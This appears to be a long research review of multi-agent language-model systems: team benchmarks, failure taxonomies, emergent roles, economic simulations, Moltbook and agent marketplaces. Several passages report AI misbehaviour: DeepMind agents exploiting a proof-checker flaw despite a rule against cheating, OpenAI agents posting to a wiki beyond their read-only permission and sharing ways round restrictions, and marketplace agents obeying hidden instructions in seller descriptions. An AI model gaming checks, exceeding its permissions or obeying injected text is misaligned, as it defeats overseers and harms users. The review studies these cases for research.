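| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrated) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debating) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debating) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
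| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Every kind of team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at crafting. The small differences in the middle rows are less certain, especially for software repair and command-line work, where each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

The agents' logs show why Minecraft and financial analysis were the two extremes. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one helper, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every helper could already see the inventory, so only the third helper did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens the team needed for reasoning. In financial analysis,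 one helper could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single agent had to work through these one at a time and covered each thinly.

Averaged over all six tasks, the best kind of team barely beat a single agent. Debating teams succeeded 47.7% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but the debating teams took 26.1 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Orchestrated teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and took 27.7 turns, while hybrid teams succeeded 45.2% of the time and took 44.3 turns.

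It is unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues report equal numbers of reasoning tokens, but their settings allowed a single agent at most 10 rounds of action, while an orchestrator's three helpers could take up to 45 in total. Extra attempts may therefore explain some of the improvement in financial analysis, but they cannot explain the losses in Minecraft.

#### Is there a ceiling?

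Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. At that point there is less room to improve, but coordination takes as much effort as before. Only some of the results fit this conclusion. Teams did worse than a single agent in Minecraft and software repair, where the single agent was above the threshold. On office tasks the single agent scored even higher, but debating teams still gained a little. In command-line work the single agent was well below the threshold, and orchestrated teams still did worse.

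The statistical evidence for the ceiling is weaker than they suggest when they call it their most robust finding. A ceiling means that adding agents helps less when a single agent already scores high. Their estimate of this effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.105) in a check that allows for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The estimate that remains significant shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent already does well. The threshold did fit 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either software repair or command-line work, so it may still be a useful rule of thumb.

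#### Errors and team size

Kim and colleagues also report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computation results from coordination failures, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. Teams of independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents.

An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. Agents sometimes overlooked facts they had established earlier, at a rate of 8.3% in orchestrated teams and 24.1% among independent agents. Letting the helpers also message one another raised the rate of misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar errors from 1.8% in orchestrated teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

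In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams based on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Debating teams based on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. The formula predicts such a peak. Kim and colleagues also argue that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four, but the peak at seven suggests this is not a general limit.

#### Other tests on a fixed budget

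A single agent keeps everything it has read in one running record, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) builds on this difference to develop a mathematical theory of when a team beats the best single agent on the same budget. The theory also assumes that each agent can read only a limited amount of text. Under these constraints, adding agents helps in some conditions and must fail in others.

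*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better than teams on questions that require several linked facts when both could use the same number of tokens for thinking. Teams became competitive when the single agent could no longer make good use of everything in its record. This suggests that teams are most useful when a job involves more material than one agent can handle well, as the financial questions may have. The paper also cites Anthropic's view from 2025 that much of the apparent advantage of teams comes from the extra compute they use.

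### How teams fail

Success rates don't show why a team failed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams came from seven open-source systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. These rates are not directly comparable because the systems faced different tests.

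Six experts first read about 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and noted every kind of failure they saw. Three of them then labelled small batches separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. This produced a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A language model matched the experts' labels 94% of the time in a test, and then labelled the full collection.

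| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 24% | checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

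One team of agents had to log in to a service on a user's behalf. The agent responsible for the telephone service knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login failed repeatedly, and eventually the task failed too. Another team wrote a chess program and checked that the code would compile, but not that the program followed the rules of chess, so an unusable game passed review.

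A single agent can also have some of these failures, such as repeating itself, misreading the request or acting against its own reasoning. The last of these makes up two-fifths of the failures listed as misalignment between agents. Cemri and colleagues did not run single agents on the same tasks, so their percentages show how teams fail but not how many of the failures result from dividing the work.

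"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" argues that the design of a team matters as well as the quality of its model. It tested this on ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company and originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. Clearer roles, including a rule that only a senior agent could end a discussion, raised this to 11. A new workflow, which ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, raised it to 13, though ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. On HumanEval, an easier programming test where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the new workflow added only two percentage points.

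A design that prevents one kind of failure can leave others. With the same model and tasks, a system called MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and misalignment failures than another system, ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many checking failures. MetaGPT relies on written procedures for each role, while ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing.

Later work has found the classification useful but incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three cases in which teams estimated probabilities badly. In one, a clear failure of checking, each agent passed its work to the next, and the team reached a confident estimate because no agent had checked whether the initial evidence had any substance. In another, agents that were supposed to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint, which doesn't match any single kind of failure in the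 classification.

Labels from language models also call for some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing teams of agents, found that several models given the same results and definitions could still disagree about why a team had failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes its own list of labels, allows a failure to have more than one because causes often interact.

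### Have newer models changed the picture?

Cemri and colleagues used models no newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main results of Kim and colleagues cover models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a revision of their paper they repeated the web research task with three newer models.

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

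The best team beat the single agent with all three models. Its lead was smallest with the model that did best alone, as we would expect if there were a ceiling. With the two Gemini models, unlike the older ones, even independent agents slightly outperformed a single agent, but they still did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2.

The formula that Kim and colleagues had fitted to their results was less accurate in the new test. It had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. For all three newer models, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, but orchestrated or debating teams did better every time. The new test covers only web research, so it doesn't show whether newer models still lose as much by dividing a task like crafting in Minecraft.

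For every model that *CooperBench* (2026) tested, two agents that each had to add a feature to the same program succeeded less often than one agent that had to add both, even though the pair could exchange messages. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Separate mistakes alone would not cause such a steep decline. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, a pair would succeed about 69% of the time and a group of four about 47%.

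*CooperBench* appeared in January 2026. In Anthropic's game experiment seven months later, newer models merged far more of their changes than older ones did under the same instructions. This is some evidence against a conjecture by Cemri and colleagues that better models alone would leave many of the failures in place, since the newer models reduced at least one of them. Assigned roles, which had helped ChatDev, made little difference in Anthropic's experiment. But apart from the models, Anthropic varied only the instructions, and ChatDev improved most when its workflow could no longer end before the reviewers were satisfied with the program.

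## Do agents form roles, norms and institutions on their own?

ChatDev has a chief technology officer because its designers wrote that role into the prompts. In most of the teams described so far, people chose the roles, the order of work and who made the final decisions. Other researchers have put agents in a shared world, left some of these choices open and recorded what developed.

The results often look like human society. Agents take up farming, pay taxes, lend to one another and break election promises. The prompts may have led them to do so, or the language models may be repeating what they learned from human writing about how villages and elections work. The difference matters because a pattern that comes from a prompt may vanish when someone rewrites the prompt, while one that comes from training is likely to recur wherever people use the model, and can do real good or harm. But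 a pattern that comes from training doesn't show that agents could invent an institution people have never had.

### A village in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the developer Altera.AL, describes Minecraft simulations with 10 to more than 1,000 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that year.

Earlier agents often said things that didn't match what they were doing. If someone asked an agent what it was eating, it might answer "a bagel" while eating nothing, and later conclude from its own answer that it didn't need food. It might also promise another agent a pickaxe while a separate part of its program sent it exploring. Altera addressed this by running ten modules at the same time, all reading and writing one shared record of the agent's state. Fast modules react to danger while slow ones plan. A central controller receives a condensed version of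 the record, makes the main decision and sends it to the other modules, so that the agent's speech matches its actions. A social awareness module tracks what other agents are doing and how they seem to feel.

#### Roles

The researchers put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes to see whether roles would develop. All had the same personality, the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village, and the same memories of where the farm, forest and cave were. Every five to ten seconds, each agent generated a subgoal. GPT-4o then inferred a role from each set of five successive subgoals.

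The agents became farmers, miners, guards, engineers, explorers and blacksmiths, and their actions mostly fitted these roles. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards made fences. When the researchers changed the goal to a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists. In an artistic village, some became curators and collectors.

Without the social awareness module, the agents chose similar roles and didn't keep them. This is the best evidence that the roles came from interaction, since identical agents diverged only when they could take account of one another. But the prompt also strongly encouraged specialisation. It listed what the others were doing and included instructions to choose a subgoal that served the village, keep it until it was achieved, and not become a builder. The agents chose their own trades, but a model trained on human writing would already have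 learned that villages have farmers and blacksmiths. In another study, by Takata and colleagues, identical agents also drifted into different roles, which Lee and colleagues regard as a weaker form of individuality than having objectives of one's own.

#### Taxes

In the tax experiment, the researchers wrote a constitution that required agents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest. The village had 25 taxpayers, three campaigners who argued either for or against taxes, and an election manager. The taxpayers received ten signals in 20 minutes and had 20 seconds to pay after each one. Before the constitution changed, they paid about 20% on average, although the village had no police.

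The taxpayers commented on the constitution, the manager turned their comments into amendments, and the agents voted. The new constitution took effect halfway through. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and the taxpayers then paid 9%. Payments rose when the campaigners favoured taxes. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed the same whatever the campaigners said, so the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign. Payments rose after the vote under both kinds of campaigner when the researchers removed the agents' social, goal and grounding modules.

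In the experiment, agents followed a written rule and changed it through a vote. People had supplied the rule, the voting procedure and the signal to pay, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can create a rule themselves. The prompt for one anti-tax campaigner included the opinion that the rate should be "around 5-10%", which is the rate the village adopted.

#### Religion

The largest simulation that Altera analysed had 500 agents, spread over six towns and the countryside. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and were prompted to convert others. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours.

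By this measure, an agent that made fun of the Spaghetti Monster was a convert. Converts also could not leave the religion, so the total could never fall. The figures therefore measure how far certain words spread, and they come from a single run. Towns also developed different favourite topics, such as ecology in one and pranks in another, without any agents assigned to spread them. Agents in the countryside, who met less often, produced fewer such topics per head.

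Altera concedes that the agents can't show how democracy or money would emerge from nothing, because they use models trained on human knowledge.

### Does scarcity lead to exchange?

A simulation can leave economic behaviour more open by giving agents needs and limited resources instead of roles. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society, open to the public, that grew to tens of thousands of agents. The agents must keep up their energy and food, and they need particular materials to make each product. They trade through an automated market maker, a program that adjusts prices after each trade. Some jobs require a certain level of education and housing, and agents compete for them.

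Prices behaved in some ways like those in real markets. Extreme changes were far more common than a bell curve would predict, and large changes tended to follow other large changes. More educated agents were usually richer, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the rankings by education and wealth matched perfectly.

But the platform's rules made education a condition of access to jobs, which may have produced much of this link. The pricing program may also account for some of the sudden price changes. Users could also steer their agents with long-term goals and short commands. Fan and colleagues' controlled comparisons, with 80 agents in each version, tested the agents' planning system, not the causes of inequality.

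#### Six agents and three puzzles a day

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tried to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the agents' circumstances. In each of their worlds, six identical agents start with 38 units of energy each. An agent uses three units a day, plus a small amount every time it calls its language model, and stops permanently when it runs out. An agent that earns nothing therefore lasts less than two weeks.

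Zhang and Shang ran 24 worlds of AI agents for up to 25 days, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker awarded the units only for correct solutions. Agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give one another energy, but they were not told to trade, lend, share or keep their promises.

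In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers, totalling about 14% of the energy they earned from puzzles. In 34 cases, the recipient would otherwise have had too little energy to meet the next day's charge, and in 32 of these the transfer gave it enough. Some transfers were loans, which the recipient returned within a day.

Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles. Its agents exchanged 83 messages and held elections, but made no transfers. The researchers conclude that scarcity, communication and a means of payment are not enough to produce exchange if there is no work to do. One world is weak evidence for this, because two of the 12 worlds with puzzles had no transfers either.

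#### Elections with and without power

In half of the 12 worlds, agents elected a leader who assigned the day's puzzles. In the other half they held the same elections, but the system assigned puzzles at random and the winner had only a title.

Giving the leader real power made the agents less equal. Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member has everything. The average of the coefficients for puzzles received and energy held was 0.085 higher when leaders had power. It rose with both model families, and the overall result just met the preset threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.025). Leaders often assigned puzzles to themselves. But puzzles also went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest period an agent spent without work was 1.5 days shorter on average.

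Candidates also began to trade work for votes. Agent A5 promised agent A4 a puzzle and first choice of category in return for its support. A5 won the election but gave the puzzles to three other agents. It later admitted to A4 that it had broken its promise.

The table gives the number of such events in each set of worlds. The leader assigned the puzzles in every set except the second. A rescue is a transfer that kept an agent running for another day.

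| Condition | Worlds | Transfers | Rescues | Loans | Promises of work | Votes exchanged for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader assigns puzzles | 6 | 52 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Leader has no power | 6 | 34 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral symbols instead of political words | 4 | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy no longer matters | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

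In the third and fourth rows, Zhang and Shang tested whether the prompt explains the behaviour by removing the instruction to survive or replacing political words with neutral symbols. Agents still rescued one another about as often, which counts against the idea that they were acting out a story the prompt had suggested. The evidence on loans is less clear. The four comparison worlds had 12 loans, while each reworded set had only one. All 12 came from two worlds with GPT models, so the difference may be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that lending persists when the wording changes.

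In the last row, agents could still see and transfer energy but no longer needed it. Transfers almost stopped, while candidates made far more promises of work, 36 in all, and kept nine. The same models therefore behaved differently depending on what was at stake. They had surely learned about loans and campaign promises from human writing, but they used this knowledge where it had a purpose. The agents worked out what to do with elections and the means of transferring energy, but they did not invent these institutions, which were part of the world from the start.

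### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a game with arbitrary letters to study how conventions form. A model can't learn from human writing whether a group of agents will settle on Q or M, so the game leaves agents little to imitate.

Each turn, the game picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains its last five turns and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider group, so the agent has no instruction to help the group agree.

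With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet.

In a version of the game with two letters, agents based on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match in their first turn, and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Once a letter gains a small lead, more agents remember it as successful and use it more often, so its lead grows. As in Sugarscape, the pattern can form without any agent intending it. A mathematical model of much simpler agents gives a similar curve.

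#### A preference that no agent started with

The groups didn't choose all letters equally often. In the version with two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues found that agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third turn they chose it 56.3% of the time, and groups ended up favouring M.

The bias appeared because the agents reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. A test of each agent's first choice would have missed this, because the difference appears only after agents have interacted.

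#### How many agents can change a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people suggested that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents.

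This is good evidence that agents can form a convention without being told to agree as a group. But this is the easiest kind of convention to form, because everyone gains by agreeing, no agent has a reason to prefer one letter over another, and all the agents in a group use the same model.

### When breaking the rule pays

An agent that ignores the group's letter loses points, so the convention needs no enforcement. A limit on fishing is harder to maintain. Each fisher gains by catching more than their share, but if all do so, the fish die out and everyone loses. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim in 2024 to study how language-model agents negotiate over common resources. Zhang and Shang point out that in GovSim and similar studies the experimenters supply the dilemma. Such studies can show whether agents co-operate without a script, but not whether they would create an institution from more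 basic conditions. The dilemma is also famous, so the models' training data probably included it and the usual solutions.

Google DeepMind came across a similar problem by accident while studying how 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro would work together on 71 mathematical conjectures. The figures here come from Clark's newsletter *Import AI 472*, which described the study in September 2026. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a library of accepted proofs. A computer program checked each proof. When it accepted one, the system added the proof to the library and closed that problem to the other agents. Every agent's prompt forbade cheating and warned that cheats would receive no credit.

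After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the checking program that let false proofs through. Others saw these proofs in the library and copied the method. Over the next 27 minutes, the program marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

Nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw despite the rule, and five more refused at first but then joined in. Another 24 objected, and the other 62 never noticed what was happening. Most of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw objected, but the 14 that exploited it were enough to use up every problem.

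The objectors tried several ways to stop them. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Others stopped work in protest or asked the organisers to reopen the problems. But nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Each false proof also closed a problem that an honest agent might have been working on. One agent that switched to cheating reasoned that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

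The agents had a norm but no institution to apply it. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving such groups graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes.

#### Were the objectors imitating people?

The rule against cheating came from the prompt, but the prompt didn't ask anyone to enforce it. All the agents received the rule and shared a model, so neither the rule nor their training alone explains why some objected and others cheated. But each agent had its own mathematical persona, and they discovered the false proofs at different times and in different ways. Chance may also have played a part. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs.

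Training probably shaped how the agents protested. One wrote on the public board that "this conference is a sham", much as an angry mathematician might. Another guessed that the problems were meant to test whether it would cheat. If other objectors also suspected a test, their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do in ordinary work. A protest that imitates people can still be useful if someone is there to act on it.

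### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for agents, no experimenter wrote the rules or set the agents' goals. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, published manifestos against humanity and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that Meta bought the site in March.

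Humans may have produced some of the activity that many people took as a sign that agents were building a society. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the site had weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person was operating an account. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post under any agent's name.

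#### Looking for human influence in the timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what the agents did on their own from what their users told them to do. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, wakes an agent at set intervals, usually of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, and a user who tells it to post will disrupt that pattern.

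Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. If the average gap is four hours and the standard deviation is one hour, the result is 0.25. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in a two-week period, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were influenced by people and the rest were unclear.

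Li also traced six phenomena that drew wide attention, such as the claims of consciousness and the new religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, one followed from the platform's design, and one had mixed origins.

A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to check the method, because users had to log their agents in again afterwards. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, far more than their usual share. This suggests that they had attentive users, though not that the users wrote or ordered the posts. Li found no link between an agent's timing and two other possible signs of human direction, the wording of its posts and the characteristics of its owner's Twitter account. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, because a user can shape everything an agent posts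 by editing the file that sets out its personality. The percentages are therefore rough estimates, but they still make the most famous posts poor evidence of what agents do on their own.

#### Few conversations

The agents also interacted little with one another. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never reciprocated. Williams and Ferdinand, cited in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), also found that although nearly all active agents were connected through their interactions within a day, they responded to one another far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky.

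*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) discusses whether such posting is social at all or only "an as-if performance". It leaves open the possibility that agents have a social life quite unlike human conversation, but nobody has yet shown this on Moltbook. The religion on Moltbook is weaker evidence than the one in Minecraft, where the researchers at least knew which agents had been told to preach.

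#### A meeting place that nobody planned

Clark describes a case from June 2026 in which researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were apparently working on a task that allowed them to read the internet but not to write on it. But they found a way to post, and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share techniques for getting round their restrictions.

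OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. It is unclear from the posts how much the agents' training had prepared them for this, and wikis are a human invention. But the agents had not been prompted to set up a shared board, since doing so broke the rules of their task. Unlike most of the talk on Moltbook, their messages were also clearly useful, because each agent could use work that others had already done.

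## Do markets of AI agents work?

Agents now trade outside experiments. On 8 September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel, fill in forms, shop and negotiate for its user. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026), Americans downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in its first two weeks. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent* gives a slightly later estimate of 3.4 million. Both figures come from the market research firm Sensor Tower and count installations, so they don't show how many people let the agent spend their money. In a survey of 1,500 US consumers by the investment bank Oppenheimer, 58% said they would not share passwords with any AI agent.

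Amazon and Shopify have responded to Muse in opposite ways. Amazon blocked it within two weeks of its launch, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details and did not identify itself as an agent. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, agreed to let Muse pay through its checkout at all of them.

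Firms also use agents. The Singaporean insurer Singlife has one that handles over 20% of its email inquiries, and Amazon and Expedia have agents that answer shoppers' questions. But as Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) noted in *Magentic Marketplace*, developers designed such agents assuming the other side would not have one. Most of the evidence on markets with agents on both sides therefore comes from experiments.

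### Why buyers might gain, and how firms could respond

A household that needs a plumber might ring two firms and hire the cheaper one. Its agent could write to every firm in the city overnight, ask which can come on Thursday and haggle with the five cheapest. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to substantially reduce the effort of searching and bargaining. If the firms have agents too, the household's agent can ask them about services that no website lists, which would otherwise take a phone call to each firm.

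The Business Times opinion article *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* emphasises "inattention profits", which firms earn when customers forget to cancel subscriptions, redeem reward points or look for a cheaper mortgage. An agent that handles these tasks saves its user money, but much of the saving is a transfer from the firm rather than a gain for the economy.

Some of what buyers gain from using agents may come at the expense of other customers. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, points out in notes published in *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026) that people who forget to cancel subscriptions subsidise those who remember. If agents cancel for everyone, the price may rise for people who were already careful. Collison is unsure who would gain overall. He is more confident that firms would have a stronger reason to improve their products,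 because buyers would behave as if they had researched every purchase for ten hours. This assumes that the agents act in the buyer's interest.

Besides blocking agents, firms could respond by raising prices for everyone, charging agents more than people, or giving agents fewer options and slower delivery. The savings may therefore not last, according to the article in The Business Times.

Agents can also misjudge what their users want. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm. A user may end up with the wrong goods, and if many agents make the same mistake, prices also stop reflecting what people want and firms produce too much of the wrong thing. Prices would stay accurate if each buyer were small and the agents' mistakes were independent and cancelled out, but agents that share a model may all favour the same brand or marketplace.

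When people bargain through AI agents, each side has a reason to choose a stubborn agent, because negotiators who seem less desperate for a deal usually get better terms. Say a new floor is worth £700 to a household and costs a firm £400 to lay. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain £300. But if the household's agent refuses to pay more than £500 and the firm's agent refuses to accept less than £600, there is no deal, and the household and firm miss out on the whole £300. Hadfield and Koh see a possible "race to the bottom" here, because people can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's.

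### Choosing a restaurant

To study whole markets, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulation in which every customer and business has an agent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. If a customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, their agent searches a directory, messages some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one.

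A purchase succeeds only if it meets every requirement. If it does, the customer gains the value of the order minus the price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $10 on average, the customer gains $11 from a suitable $9 meal but loses $7 on a $7 meal at a restaurant without the required live music, so choosing on price alone is a mistake.

When the directory showed each agent only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. With an ordinary search, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored its amenities. The agents therefore benefited from talking to the businesses, but had more trouble finding the right ones.

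Longer lists of search results left customers worse off. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and apparently chose less suitable ones. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. They suspect that this tendency explains some of the losses with longer lists, since an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. It would also lead businesses to compete on speed instead of price or quality. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline,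 much as a manager in the Contract Net protocol waits for bids.

Some businesses in the simulation advertised false awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tricks. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These are 2025 models, and the market had no reviews or repeat customers, so a dishonest seller could not lose business through a bad reputation.

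### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an agent with real customers, who were the company's own staff. In the first phase, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the San Francisco office and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave the agent better tools, including an inventory that listed each item's purchase price, and the shop came to have few weeks with a loss.

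It is hard to say how much of this came from the newer models, since Anthropic changed many things at once. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, which designed clothing and other merchandise, did better, partly because its job was clearly separate.

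Customers could still exploit the shop. One persuaded the agents to agree to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, and they dropped the plan only when a colleague told them that a US law of 1958 forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice, which honest customers may like in a shopkeeper but which costs the owner money.

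### Bargaining between unequal agents

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market Anthropic ran in December 2025 in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but people were broadly satisfied, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

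Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the trades. In two of the four versions, each employee was equally likely to get an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or on the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

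The employees did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People rarely know what price a better negotiator would have obtained. If customers in ordinary commerce also fail to notice the difference, those with weak agents may have little reason to complain or switch.

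The instructions given to an agent mattered less than the model it ran on. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less when buying, and they sold for more almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. An agent can easily adopt a tone of voice, but to bargain well it must also judge how much each side needs the deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that most models did this badly. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models often conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one.

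#### How much does a weak agent cost?

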